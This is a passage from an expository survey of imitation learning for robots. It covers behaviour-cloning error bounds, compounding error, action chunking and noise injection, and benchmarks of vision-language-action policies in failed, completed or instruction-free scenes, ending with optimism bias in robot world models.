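Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the squared term in Ross and Bagnell's bound can often be avoided without asking the demonstrator more questions. Their argument starts from the fact that an average error doesn't show how mistakes are spread across recordings. Suppose a policy's average error is 0.001 on recordings of 100 steps. It might make a single mistake in one recording out of ten, or it might get 999 recordings out of 1,000 right and every step of the remaining one wrong. In use, the first policy would leave the demonstrator's path in 10% of attempts and the second in only 0.1%. Ross and Bagnell's bound has to allow for the first because it uses only the average.

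Foster and colleagues instead bound the share of attempts that contain at least one mistake. If the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same state, this share is the same whether the demonstrator or the policy is in control, because both follow the same path until they first disagree. A bound that holds on the demonstrator's states therefore also holds on the policy's states.

The training method is behaviour cloning with the *log loss*, which is also the standard pretraining loss for language models. Training minimises the sum, over every recorded step, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to the recorded action. Minimising this sum is the same as maximising the probability of the complete recorded sequences of actions, so the method fits whole trajectories. With *n* demonstrations, and with a probability of at least 1 − *δ*, the policy's expected total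 reward falls short of the demonstrator's by at most

8*R* × log(2|Π| ÷ *δ*) ÷ *n*.

Here *R* is the largest total reward that one attempt can earn and |Π| is the number of policies that training can choose between. The horizon does not appear in the formula, but it can return through the other terms. The result depends on four conditions:

- Training must be able to represent the demonstrator's policy exactly.
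- The total reward must not grow with the length of the task. A single reward for success meets this condition. If every step can earn 1, *R* equals *T* and the shortfall can grow in proportion to *T*.
- The policy must use the same parameters at every step, as nearly all modern networks do. If it has a separate rule for each step, log |Π| grows with *T*, and the square returns when every step earns a reward. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) credits Rajaraman and colleagues with proving in 2020 that the square is unavoidable in the worst case for policies stored as tables.
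- The demonstrator must always choose the same action in the same state. If the choice is partly random, the shortfall shrinks with the square root of *n*, which is slower. With rewards at every step, the number of demonstrations needed can then grow with *T*² again.

Foster and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions about the policies, querying the demonstrator during training cannot improve on this in general. This doesn't contradict the earlier work, because Ross and Bagnell study how much harm a given average error can do, whereas Foster and colleagues study how good a policy will be after a given number of demonstrations. DAgger can still help when a policy has separate rules for separate steps, or when the model being trained cannot represent the demonstrator's policy exactly. The second case is probably common in robotics, since a person steering an arm usually has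 information the cameras don't record.

Experiments by Foster and colleagues fit the theory. They trained policies to copy an expert program at a simulated walking task and the Atari game Beam Rider, and varied the length of the tasks. With the total reward scaled to the same range, longer tasks were no harder to copy, and in Beam Rider they were slightly easier.

The theorem limits how often a policy leaves the demonstrated states, but not what it does outside them. If someone bumps the table and the cup falls over, the robot is in a state the demonstrations never showed, however accurately it copies, and the theorem doesn't limit what it does next.

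The result can also fail when the demonstrator makes mistakes. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, suppose that the demonstrator takes a random wrong action in a fraction *η* of steps, and that the policy should match what the demonstrator would achieve without those errors. The number of demonstrations needed to learn from recordings alone can then grow exponentially with the horizon. Roughly, this is because few long recordings are free of errors. If the demonstrator errs in 5% of steps, only about 0.6% of 100-step recordings contain no error. The rest may go off course early and hold little information about the later part of the correct path.

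A learner needs far fewer examples if it can query the same unreliable demonstrator about the states it reaches itself, because it can stay on the right path and average out the errors in the answers. The number of examples then grows only polynomially with the horizon. Sriraman and colleagues suggest this is one reason *on-policy distillation* works well for language models. In this method, a student model generates an answer and a teacher model supplies probabilities for the next token at each point in the student's text. In tests on sums of 31 numbers and on school mathematics problems, their version of on-policy distillation performed about as well as ordinary copying when the teacher was reliable, and much better when they made the teacher noisy.

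### Why continuous actions are harder

Foster and colleagues' argument depends on counting how often the policy and the demonstrator disagree, which makes sense when actions are discrete, like words or chess moves. A robot's commands are continuous, so a learned policy will disagree with the demonstrator at almost every step, even if only by moving the gripper to 10.001 millimetres instead of 10. It is more useful to ask whether such tiny differences fade or grow.

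Suppose a deviation starts at 1 millimetre. If every step multiplies it by 0.9, it fades, and even if each step adds a new 1-millimetre error, the total never exceeds 10 millimetres. If every step multiplies it by 1.1, it grows to almost 14 metres after 100 steps. This exponential growth eventually overtakes any power of *T*.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that an imitator's errors can grow exponentially even in systems that look safe. In their main result, disturbances die out both on their own and when the demonstrator is in control, and the demonstrator's actions are deterministic and vary smoothly with the state. Yet any method that learns only from the demonstrations and returns a similarly smooth, deterministic policy can make errors in use that are exponentially larger than its errors on the demonstrator's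 states.

The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own demonstrator. The demonstrations don't contain enough information to tell the systems apart. Each demonstrator's actions keep its own system stable but would destabilise the other. A policy that did nothing would be safe in both systems, but it would imitate either demonstrator poorly. Any compromise the learner chooses destabilises one of the systems, and small errors then grow.

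Simchowitz and colleagues simulated such a system. At first, doing nothing and acting at random both produced larger errors than the learned policies. But those errors did not accumulate, and by the end both approaches performed better than every learned policy.

Plain behaviour cloning avoids the result if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the usual path. Policies can also avoid it if they are less smooth, use randomness that depends on the state, or take account of more than the current state. But if disturbances grow when uncorrected, every method that learns from ordinary demonstrations alone has exponential error in the worst case.

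These results concern the hardest systems, not typical ones. Foster and colleagues' walking task also had continuous actions, yet longer walks were no harder to copy. Rounding the commands to a fixed set of values lets a network predict them like words, but it does not remove all the difficulty. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) shows that the error from rounding adds to the error from limited data, and that in general the total can grow in proportion to the number of steps. More demonstrations reduce only the error from limited data.

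### What action chunking and added noise repair

Most current robot policies use *action chunking*. The policy predicts a sequence of actions from one observation, and the robot carries out some or all of them before the policy receives a new observation. Engineers call this *open-loop* execution. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proved that sufficiently long chunks keep errors from growing exponentially when disturbances die out by themselves. During a chunk, the policy can't react to its own small deviations, so it can't amplify them, and they have time to fade.

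Many robot arms roughly meet this condition. The policy outputs a target position, and a fast, simple controller moves the arm there and corrects small disturbances on the way.

Chunking is not enough when disturbances grow unless something corrects them. In that case, the data have to change. In *noise injection*, software adds small random disturbances to the demonstrator's commands. The demonstrator has to correct the resulting deviations, so the recordings include states slightly off the usual path together with the right response. Zhang and colleagues prove that this keeps errors from growing exponentially, provided the demonstrator's own behavior makes disturbances die out. They also point out that random noise covers the directions in which errors would grow, so nobody needs to identify them in advance.

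Sriraman and colleagues' finding that noisy demonstrations are harmful seems to conflict with this. In their setting, the policy learns to copy the wrong actions. With noise injection, the disturbance creates an unusual state, and the policy learns how the demonstrator responds.

Unlike DAgger, noise injection does not require the demonstrator to come back after each round of training. On a simulated running robot, Zhang and colleagues found that enough noise improved the learned policy about as much as more elaborate methods that collect data in rounds. On a simulated humanoid, those methods sometimes did worse than noise, in part because bad early policies reached states that were not useful to label. But small disturbances only produce data close to the demonstrated path. Jostling the arm slightly as it carries the cup would not produce recordings of a cup lying on the floor.

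### Whether chunking works by limiting compounding error

With chunking, a robot cannot respond to a slipping cup until it finishes the current chunk. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) tested whether long open-loop execution helps by limiting compounding error. They suspected that it mostly compensates for a lack of memory. Many policies receive only the latest one or two camera frames, while human demonstrators act on things they remember.

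*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) reports that demonstrators in a drawer-opening task stopped for several steps when the gripper reached the handle, perhaps to make sure of the grip. The images hardly change during the pause, so a policy without memory can't tell how long it has lasted. The policy learns to start pulling with some probability at each step, and may pull too early or keep waiting. A chunk, which is a sequence of actions predicted together, can contain the whole pause and the pull that follows.

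Zeng and colleagues wrote two programs that demonstrate how to screw a leg into a table top in simulation. The first chooses actions using only the current and previous states, which the trained policy also receives. The second adds hidden plans, pauses of up to 16 steps and repeated attempts to line up the leg. Policies trained on the first program's demonstrations did best when they received a new observation after every action. Policies trained on the second program's demonstrations did best with action chunks of intermediate length, as policies trained on human demonstrations usually do. Three other simulated tasks showed the same difference between scripted and human demonstrators.

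They then tried to reduce compounding error directly. If it were the main reason to use long chunks, reducing it should make short chunks work best. With only 100 demonstrations, even the policy that copied the first program did best with chunks of four actions, which suggests that compounding error mattered. But neither increasing the data from 200 to 1,000 demonstrations nor adding three rounds of DAgger-style corrections, with 40 new demonstrations each, changed the best length much. The corrections did reduce basic failures such as missed insertions. However, policies trained on the second program's demonstrations still hovered or lined up the leg repeatedly, probably because the corrections contained the same hidden pauses.

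On-policy data can't supply information that the policy's input lacks. Bagnell describes a similar limit in a small aircraft that learned to fly through a forest with DAgger. It would dodge a tree, the tree would leave the camera's view, and the aircraft would fly sideways into it while avoiding another.

More memory did help the policy. When a real robot had to tip a single pill out of a bottle, the best policy with two frames of memory used chunks of eight actions and succeeded in 75% of 20 trials. The best policy with eight frames used chunks of two actions and succeeded in 90%. With so few trials, this difference in success could be due to chance, but the best chunk length was also shorter with longer memory in all four simulated tasks.

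Zhang and colleagues found that long chunks helped on one simulated task even when the demonstrator used no memory. Zeng and colleagues suggest the policy may have had too few demonstrations. They also note that the demonstrator succeeded only about 70% of the time and that the dataset included only the successes. Discarding failures can make the remaining actions seem to depend on the past even if the demonstrator's choices did not.

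Lazzati and colleagues give compounding error a larger role. They tested *delayed policies*, which choose a new action at every step but base it on an observation from several steps earlier. A delayed policy makes as many decisions as an ordinary one, so if chunking worked by reducing the number of decisions, delay should not help. These are the success rates on Libero-90, a collection of 90 simulated tasks, and on Tool Hang, a more precise assembly task:

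| Policy | Libero-90 | Tool Hang |
|---|---|---|
| New observation at every step | 68.9% | 28.0% |
| Action chunks | 89.2% | 75.2% |
| Fixed delay | 94.0% | 51.6% |
| Random delay at every step | 93.6% | 71.8% |

Policies that acted on delayed observations did at least as well as chunking on Libero-90. Lazzati and colleagues argue that an earlier observation is usually closer to the demonstrated states because fewer errors had accumulated by then. They prove that in smooth systems a delayed policy has the same limit on compounding error as a chunked one. On Tool Hang, a fixed delay recovered only half of the benefit, while a random delay recovered most of it. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the difference to combining predictions from observations of different ages, which works like averaging the answers of several models.

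Across the Libero-90 tasks, they also found little relation between how much chunking helped and how strongly the demonstrators' actions seemed to depend on the past. The small number of demonstrations may explain why this appears to contradict Zeng and colleagues. Each Libero task has 50, fewer than the 100 at which Zeng and colleagues found that compounding error mattered. With so few demonstrations, a small error is more likely to take the robot somewhere that none of them covers.

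## Robots in failed, finished and taskless scenes

Several research groups have tested trained policies outside the demonstrated states, in scenes where something has already gone wrong, nobody has asked for anything, or the task is already done.

Most of these policies are *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Developers usually take a network pretrained on pictures and text and train it on robot demonstrations. Many of the tests use LIBERO, the collection of simulated household tasks that includes Libero-90. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's standard test reuses the training tasks and moves the objects only slightly. A policy can therefore score above 90% largely by repeating memorised movements.

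### Starting from a failure

To compare how policies recover, an experimenter has to put each one in the same failed scene. *RoboRecover* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) did this by replaying recorded attempts in two simulators, LIBERO and RoboTwin. Annotators watched each attempt and marked the point where it went off course and never recovered. The software resets the scene, repeats the recorded actions up to that point, and hands control to the policy under test, which gets the original instruction and a full allowance of steps.

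The benchmark has 2,000 such scenes and reserves 400 for testing. On RoboTwin, every scene comes from an attempt that a policy failed on its own. On LIBERO, most come from attempts where software added random errors to the robot's movements during the first 150 steps. For some others, a person steered the robot into trouble and then finished the task, showing that recovery was possible.

All six policies succeeded at least 85.17% of the time from normal starts on LIBERO. From the failed scenes, the best policy, Physical Intelligence's π0.5, succeeded 64.40% of the time. UnifoLM, which did best from normal starts, fell from 98.83% to 48.00%. On RoboTwin, the best policy fell from 83.75% to 59.50%, but π0.5, which was already weak there, fell only from 34.50% to 32.60%.

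These rates depend on how Li and colleagues chose the scenes. They ran four policies five times each from every candidate scene and kept the scene only if between 2 and 18 of the 20 attempts succeeded. These four were also among the six policies tested, so 64.40% is not an estimate of how often π0.5 recovers from failures in general. Most of the scenes were recoverable, however. A human operator recovered in 82% of a sample of 50 from LIBERO, and at least one policy succeeded at least once in 399 of the 400 test scenes.

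Policies also differed in which scenes they could recover from. On RoboTwin, each of the four policies that supplied the failures recovered from its own failures in 15% to 20% of attempts, while the best other policy recovered in 58% to 70%. Part of this gap comes from selection, because the collection included only scenes where the source policy had failed. A single policy's recovery rate also varied with the stage of the task. LingBot-VA recovered 86% of the time when it had to approach an object again from a bad position, but 22% of the time when the position went wrong while it was placing the object.

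Recovering from a failure is a different ability from coping with a scene that is unfamiliar at the start. On a separate test that changes conditions such as the camera angle or lighting before the robot moves, Cosmos-Policy scored 82.2% and Fast-WAM 51.5%. In the failed LIBERO scenes, they recovered at similar rates, 52.10% and 54.00% respectively.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-RECOVER*, avoided artificial errors altogether. They ran six policies on 130 tasks, had a vision-language model find the failure in each video, and retrieved the simulator's record of the scene at that moment. They later trained policies on human recoveries and ran them too, to collect further failures. The result is 2,178 scenes, which the vision-language model sorted into four levels:

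- *Retry*: the attempt failed but the scene is essentially unchanged, so the robot can repeat the action.
- *Adapt*: the object has moved a little but is still usable.
- *Restore the object*: the robot has to put the object right before it can continue, for instance after displacing a bowl.
- *Clear the surroundings*: something that was not part of the task is now in the way.

The table gives the highest success rate that any of the six tested policies reached.

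| LIBERO task group | Retry | Adapt | Restore the object | Clear the surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 40.8% | 13.2% | 14.2% | 12.4% |
| Object | 56.4% | 41.9% | 35.2% | 12.2% |
| Goal | 56.9% | 41.8% | 8.9% | 3.9% |
| LIBERO-100 | 39.4% | 20.6% | 17.6% | 0.0% |

Even when the robot only had to try again, the best policies failed about half the time. The decline towards the right is harder to interpret, because the later levels also require more work, which would make them harder even in familiar surroundings. The individual figures also need some caution, because the paper lists identical success rates for two different policies at all four levels on LIBERO-100, which is unlikely if both sets are correct.

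Robots also recovered less often as action chunks, which delay their response to a slip, grew from 4 steps to 32. Adding human recoveries to the training data raised success by between 0.1 and 7.3 percentage points, depending on the policy and the task group.

### Putting the robot back in a familiar state

If a policy fails because the robot's state is unfamiliar, moving the robot to a familiar one should help without changing the network. Li and colleagues tried a version of this by starting π0.5 from a point 30 steps before the marked failure, and its success rate rose from 64.4% to 74.0%.

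In *Low-Cost Mobile Bimanual Manipulation for Long-Horizon Toilet Cleaning*, Schreiber, Burdiek and colleagues (2026) tested a robot with two small arms on a wheeled base. It had to fetch a sponge, scrub a stain on a toilet seat, flip the sponge, wipe the seat and put the sponge away. In 20 attempts, the older model π0 removed the stain completely 60% of the time, or 70% if barely visible traces were allowed. Its main failures were getting stuck under the toilet seat and not moving on to the next stage. When the robot was stuck, a person could intervene once by moving it to a position like those in the training data. With this help, success rose to 90%.

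That is four more successes out of 20, and a second try without the help might have produced some of them. The same help gave π0.5 no extra successes, because it typically returned to the position where it had been stuck. Returning a robot to familiar states helps little if the policy immediately leaves them again. The training data also included 50 recordings of people correcting the robot after it had gone wrong, so it did show some recoveries.

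Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Task Update Benchmark (DTU-Bench)*, made a more controlled comparison. They changed the instruction while a simulated robot was already working, for example from putting alphabet soup in a basket to putting cream cheese there. When the change came before the robot had grasped anything, π0.5 completed the new task in 0 of 50 trials and another policy, DM0.5, in 4. When a simple program first moved the arm from the same recorded states back to its starting pose, π0.5 succeeded in 20 trials and DM0.5 in 25.

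Another test suggests why this helped. When the arm stayed where it was, both policies first touched the nearer object in every trial, whichever object the instruction named. After the arm returned to a neutral pose, DM0.5 first touched the named object in all 40 trials, and π0.5 did so in 29. In the demonstrations, an arm close to the soup presumably always went on to pick up the soup, so the arm's position predicted the next action as well as the instruction did.

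Once the robot was holding the wrong object, moving the arm back to the start helped only if the program opened the gripper first. Opening it dropped the object in 49 of 50 trials for each policy. Returning to the start can also undo useful progress. When only the destination had changed, returning the arm before the grasp cut π0.5's successes from 21 of 25 to 16.

All three experiments changed the robot's state but not its training data. They are good evidence that a policy can fail at a task from one state and succeed from another, but they can't establish that missing demonstrations caused the difference, because starting with the arm raised and unobstructed also makes the task easier.

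### Scenes with nothing to do

A robot might receive an empty instruction if its speech recognition drops a sentence. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested empty instructions in a simulated LIBERO kitchen where ten tasks are possible with the same objects. They ran six policies from 200 starting positions each. The robot counted as staying still if it touched nothing, completed nothing and kept its arm within 5 centimetres of where it began.

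No policy stayed still in any of the 1,200 trials. Five of the six often went on to complete one of the kitchen's tasks.

| Policy | Completes the task it was given | Completes some task when given none |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.0% | 94.0% |
| GR00T N1.7, trained by Jang and colleagues | 92.5% | 63.0% |
| Evo-1 | 92.0% | 56.5% |
| GR00T N1.7, NVIDIA's version | 96.0% | 43.5% |
| Fast-WAM | 95.5% | 30.5% |
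| SmolVLA | 75.5% | 2.5% |

Five of the six policies each concentrated on one or two tasks. π0.5, for instance, most often put the bowl on the plate. SmolVLA rarely finished a task, but it also had a default, touching the stove first in 198 of its 200 trials. All six policies started from the same scenes, so these default tasks must come from the policies and their training.

The instruction affected which task the robot did, but did not control whether it started one. When the instruction named a possible task other than the one the starting scene was made for, the two GR00T policies completed the named task in 92.0% and 96.0% of trials. When told to do something impossible, such as "eat the cream cheese", they always moved, and they completed some real task in 61.0% and 73.0% of trials.

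Jang and colleagues trace this to the demonstrations. Each one begins with an instruction and ends when the task is complete, and some developers also delete idle steps. As a result, the training data contain no examples where the right response is to hold still.

To test this, they trained four policies from the same network and the same 200 demonstrations. One was trained normally. For the other three, they changed about 15% of the training examples, replacing the instruction with an empty string, a neutral sentence or random letters, and the recorded action with holding still. When given an empty instruction, "do something" or "xxx", the normally trained policy completed a task in 60.5% to 63.0% of trials. The other three never did so in 1,800 trials, and they almost never touched anything. They still succeeded in 91.5% to 95.0% of trials with ordinary instructions. Because these three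 policies differed from the first only in the replaced examples, this is strong evidence that the lack of examples of holding still without a task caused the unwanted tasks.

The repair was limited, however. The arm often drifted more than 5 centimetres as small movements added up, and how often this happened varied greatly between the three training runs. The policies had also learned to hold still for text that did not look like a task, but not for impossible tasks. When the instruction named an object that wasn't in the kitchen, all three policies moved every time and completed some other task in 66% to 70% of trials, about as often as the normally trained policy.

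Telling the robot to wait did not replace training. Adding "if no task is given do not move" to the instruction did not keep any of the six policies still, and it cut SmolVLA's success rate on ordinary tasks from 75.5% to 1.0%. A separate program worked better: it compared the actions a policy generated for the given instruction and for an empty one, and kept the arm still if they were nearly the same. This worked well for five policies but wrongly blocked π0.5 on 22% of ordinary instructions.

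A robot may have nothing to do, even when its instruction is sensible, because an object is missing. Zhou and colleagues removed a bottle of salad dressing from a scene and told the robot to put the bottle in a basket. The robot reached for the place where the bottle usually stood and closed its gripper on nothing. It also made nearly the same movements when given nonsense text as it did with the original instruction. Zhou and colleagues describe these cases but don't count them, so it isn't clear how common they are.

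The salad dressing task comes from a part of LIBERO where the layout of the objects identifies the task. In the kitchen that Jang and colleagues used, ten tasks share one layout, so a policy has to use the instruction to tell them apart. This would explain why the instruction mattered there but not in the salad dressing scene. If the layout is enough to predict the demonstrator's actions, training does not require a policy to use the instruction or to check that the object exists.

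*Spa-Bench* (Tien-Smith, Pidden and Potamias, 2026) tested whether a real robot arm would stay still when a request called for no action. In some trials the requested result already held. For example, the robot was asked to leave exactly two objects in a bowl that contained two. In other trials, no object fitted the description. A trial counted as a success only if the arm did not move at all. Three policies were tested on four kinds of task, with 20 trials of each, and succeeded in only 20.0% to 23.8% of trials.

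Nearly all of these successes came from the counting task, where the policies stayed still 80% to 85% of the time. On two other tasks, which asked for an object in a given state or at a given place in a row, they never stayed still. The counting result may not show that the policies recognized the job was done, because they also tended to stay still when they should have moved. They failed all 150 counting trials with combinations left out of the training instructions, and in 148 of them the robot did nothing.

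A fifth task included a control for policies that stay still without recognizing that the task is done. The robot had to put one object next to another. When the object was already there, the policies correctly stayed still in 75% to 95% of trials, but when it was in the wrong place, they succeeded in only 5% to 15%. Tien-Smith and colleagues conclude that the policies mostly tended to stay still whenever the two objects were close together. A test of inaction needs matching trials that require action, because otherwise a policy that is merely stuck will score well.

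### Reaching the goal without stopping

In *object-goal navigation*, a simulated robot must find a named kind of object in a home it has never seen, and decide for itself when to issue a stop command beside it. In *STOPWATCH*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to copy a program that explores efficiently. When the target was a kind of object the policy had never been trained to find, it came within 0.25 metres of the object in 76% of attempts but succeeded in only 52%, often walking straight past.

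The copied search worked for new targets because the program explores the same way whatever it is looking for. But stopping depends on recognising the target, and each demonstration contains only one stop, at the end. The training set has about 3.1 million demonstrations and 250 million frames, so roughly one action in 80 is a stop. All of these stops are beside the kinds of object used as training targets.

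Liu and colleagues then gave the policy correct text before each action, listing the objects in view and the distance to the target. Success rose to 89%, and failures after reaching the target fell from 24% of attempts to 5%. The policy no longer stopped in the wrong place.

The number of stops therefore can't be the whole explanation, because the demonstrations still had only one each. That was enough to teach the policy to stop when the text reported that the target was close, but not to recognize from images alone that it had reached a new kind of object. Liu and colleagues didn't vary the number of stops in training, so they can't say how much additional stops would have helped. The text must also have improved the search itself, since the policy succeeded in 89% of attempts but had previously come near the target in only 76%.

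In normal use nobody can supply perfect text, so the full system has a second model that writes it from the camera images. That model learns from labels on every frame, not just from the last action. On a cleaned-up version of a standard test with new kinds of target, the system succeeded 69.6% of the time, compared with 60.8% for the best earlier system. When given correct text, it succeeded 91.6% of the time, so most of its remaining failures come from errors in perception rather than in choosing actions.

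### What evaluators miss after the first success

Robot arms rarely have to issue a stop command in tests, because the evaluation software usually ends the run. *RoboRecover* ends a trial as soon as the task's success condition holds. *LIBERO-PRO*'s formal definition of success requires the goal to hold at only one step. Ending a run early saves time, but it prevents researchers from seeing what the policy would have done next.

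The software in *Agent Priors-guided Policy Learning*, for example, stopped runs early by mistake. A language model chose which trained policy should control the arm at each stage. All 173 successful runs in the project's tests of changed starting points, goals and task sequences ended after the goal had held for only one step. In one of them, the robot had to store a block in a drawer and leave the drawer open. The software recorded a success while the block was still falling at about 1.66 metres per second (the speed reached after a drop of about 14 centimetres), and nobody checked where the block ended up.

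Scoring only the final state can also mislead. The same project checked a policy that turns a peg and holds it ready for insertion. In all 12 checks, the peg reached the required position between steps 347 and 384 but had lost it by step 570, when the software scored the run. The policy scored 0 out of 12, although another policy could have taken over while the peg was in position. The training clips for each skill deliberately included the start of the next one, so the policy may have been moving on to the next skill, as it had learned to do.

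Jiang and colleagues let policies continue after success and scored them in both ways. After each change of instruction, the robot had 300 steps, even if it completed the new task early. One score required the goal to hold for ten steps in a row, and another required it to hold at the end. In tasks where the new instruction changed the required final condition of the scene, the difference was enormous:

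| Policy | Goal held for ten steps | Goal held at the end |
|---|---|---|
| DM0.5 | 64.9% | 0.22% |
| π0.5 | 62.9% | 0.67% |

Each policy had 450 trials, so the second column amounts to one success for DM0.5 and three for π0.5. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, the robot leaves a drawer open for a while and then closes it. A test that stopped at the first success would have given both policies credit for following the new instruction.

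In most cases the robots were probably still following the old instruction. Jiang and colleagues restored 94 recorded states and continued from each twice, once with the old instruction and once with the new. In 37 pairs the new goal held for ten steps under both instructions, and in three it held only under the new instruction. All 37 involved a changed final condition, so the robot met the new goal on its way to the old one.

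These trials therefore do not measure how often a policy undoes a task it has completed when the instruction stays the same. An evaluator could measure this by letting the robot keep running under the same instruction after its first success, then checking the scene again at the end.

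## Video models that predict success and lose the aftermath

An evaluator can learn what a policy does in an unfamiliar scene by running it there. An easier check is to use a world model, which predicts the result of an action before the robot moves. Suppose the cup robot is holding the cup near the shelf and its software proposes 100 action sequences. Half would leave the cup standing on the shelf, and half would drop it. For each sequence, the world model generates a video or a *value*, which is a score for how well the sequence should turn out. The robot then carries out one of the sequences with a good prediction.

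This works only if the predictions separate good sequences from bad ones. If 50 of 100 sequences are good, and the model predicts success for 45 of the good ones and 40 of the bad ones, 53% of the approved sequences will work, barely better than picking at random. If it predicts success for 45 good ones and 10 bad ones, 82% will work. A developer who used the first model to test a policy without hardware would also overestimate the policy, because one that succeeds half the time would appear to succeed in 85 attempts out of 100.

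### Failing actions that look successful

*MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) defines *optimism bias* as the share of failing action sequences for which a model's video shows the task succeeding. Robot training data consist mostly of successes, partly because dataset builders discard failures. Yang and colleagues suspect that models therefore learn to predict success from how the scene looks and give the action little weight.

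One example comes from Wan2.2, a general video model that takes text instructions. The prompt described a humanoid robot that reaches for a milk carton and "then attempts to lift the carton but failed". In the video, the robot grasps the carton and lifts it cleanly. The carton looks right in all 16 frames that an automatic judge checked, so the error can't be seen in the picture alone.

Yang and colleagues attribute this to training data that showed mostly successful robots. The words "but failed" may also have had little effect on Wan2.2, just as "not" tended to have little effect on the caption-trained models. Because the prompt stated the outcome, the example shows a model departing from a description but doesn't test whether a model can predict the result of a motor command.

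For models that take motor commands, Yang and colleagues alter a recorded command sequence that succeeds so that it should fail, and keep the first image the same. The six alterations are weakening the grip, letting go while carrying the object, opening the hand too early, shaking the arms during contact, tilting the wrists, and reaching too far. A vision-language model then compares late frames from the predictions for the original and altered commands. If the object is in the same place or condition in most of them, the case counts as optimism.

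After further training on mostly successful demonstrations by one type of humanoid robot, the 2-billion-parameter version of DreamDojo, a robot world model, showed the task completed in 92% of ordinary cases, up from 14%. But it avoided optimism in only 23.1% of altered cases, down from 48.7%. The same kind of training raised the 14-billion-parameter version's task completion from 18% to 92% and left its score for avoiding optimism unchanged at 12.8%. Yang and colleagues did not give any model a matching amount of training on failures, so their results don't establish that a lack of failures caused the smaller model's drop.

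*MiraBench* also assumes that the altered actions always fail. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran the same six kinds of alteration at five strengths in the LIBERO simulator, and 1,196 of the 1,680 altered sequences still completed the task. They used a different robot, so the proportion may not be the same for *MiraBench*, but some of the predictions it counts as optimistic may have been correct.

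### What one action per situation can teach

Xu and colleagues give a mathematical reason why demonstrations may not teach a model the effects of actions. Let *x* be a situation, *a* an action and *f*(*x*, *a*) the model's prediction of success. Suppose the recordings contain only one action for each situation, the demonstrator's choice *d*(*x*). A second model, *h*(*x*) = *f*(*x*, *d*(*x*)), ignores the action. On every recorded example, *h* makes the same prediction as *f*, so the two have the same training error.

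In the cup clips, the operator always opens the gripper gently when it is holding the cup just above the shelf. A model can therefore fit these clips equally well by learning what opening the gripper does or by drawing the cup standing on the shelf regardless of the command. The policy that reached for a missing bottle of salad dressing probably ignored its instruction for a similar reason.

The argument shows only that a model can fit the data while ignoring actions. A trained network may still learn what an action does from related situations elsewhere in its data.

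If the data instead contain two actions from the same situation, one that succeeded and one that failed, a model that ignores the action must give both the same probability of success. Its best choice is 50%, which gives a total log loss of 2 × ln 2, or about 1.39, for the pair. A model that uses the action can bring the loss close to zero, so training on such pairs penalises a model for ignoring actions. Xu and colleagues prove this for a simplified training objective, not for the objectives that world models use in practice.

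### Running the altered actions

Xu and colleagues built a method called CureWM on this idea:

1. Take a successful demonstration and identify when the arm approaches, grasps, carries and places the object.
2. Keep the actions up to a chosen moment and alter the later ones in one of the six ways, at several strengths.
3. Run the altered sequence in a simulator or on a real robot, record it, and label it according to whether the task succeeded.
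4. Use a kind of alteration only if its failure rate never falls as its strength increases.
5. Train the existing model further on the failures, the surviving successes and its original data, without changing its architecture or training objective.

The main test used Cosmos Policy, a network that outputs actions, future images and values. Its original LIBERO data had 2,000 records, which already included 300 failed attempts by policies. CureWM added 242 failures and 580 successes, all made by altering a small set of demonstrations.

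Xu and colleagues then tested the model on 484 failures made from other demonstrations, counting a prediction as optimistic if its value was above 0.5. After extra training on the original data alone, the model made optimistic predictions for 79.5% of these failures. Across four separately trained CureWM models, the figure ranged from 30.2% to 43.0% and averaged 37.9%. In the best of the four, the average value fell from 0.602 to 0.300 for failing actions, but only from 0.605 to 0.582 for successful ones. The probability that a random success received a higher value than a random failure rose from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 74%.

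Most of the demonstrations behind the 484 failures were in the original data, so the test was not entirely new to the models. Only 53 failures came from demonstrations outside that data. For these, optimistic predictions fell from 28.3% to 11.3%, but all 53 came from three demonstrations.

The improvement was also uneven, coming mainly from weak grips, early releases and tilted wrists. When the alteration was a shaking arm, the model still couldn't distinguish failures from successes. Xu and colleagues left some kinds of alteration out of training, one at a time. Predictions for the missing kind often improved anyway, but for tilted wrists they got worse on one of two test sets.

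To test whether other failures would work as well, Xu and colleagues ran the released policy 8,000 times and collected its failures. They trained one model on 140 of these and another on 140 failures from altered demonstrations. Both models received the same number of failures per task, the same 580 added successes and the same number of training steps.

| Training data | Optimistic predictions | Average value, failing actions | Average value, successful actions |
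|---|---|---|---|
| Original data only | 79.3% | 0.594 | 0.597 |
| Plus the policy's own failures | 66.9% | 0.545 | 0.559 |
| Plus failures from altered demonstrations | 46.9% | 0.463 | 0.587 |

The policy's own failures lowered both averages by similar amounts. The failures from altered demonstrations mostly lowered the values of failing actions, as the argument about pairs predicts. But the test failures came from the same six kinds of alteration, which favours the model trained on those alterations. The two sets of failures also differed in what went wrong and when. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the content of the added data reduced optimism, but weaker evidence that the shared starting situations were the reason.

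### When a model is merely pessimistic

Xu and colleagues found that Cosmos Policy came close to predicting failure for every action on LIBERO-10, a group of ten longer tasks. It made optimistic predictions for only 2.5% of failures, but it also predicted failure for over 99% of successes. A model that always predicted failure would have no optimism bias, but it would be useless for choosing a plan. The released model already had this problem, and CureWM left both figures almost unchanged. The problem may arise because training reduces the value of a success by 1% for each remaining step, so even a certain success has a value below 0.5 when 69 or more steps remain.

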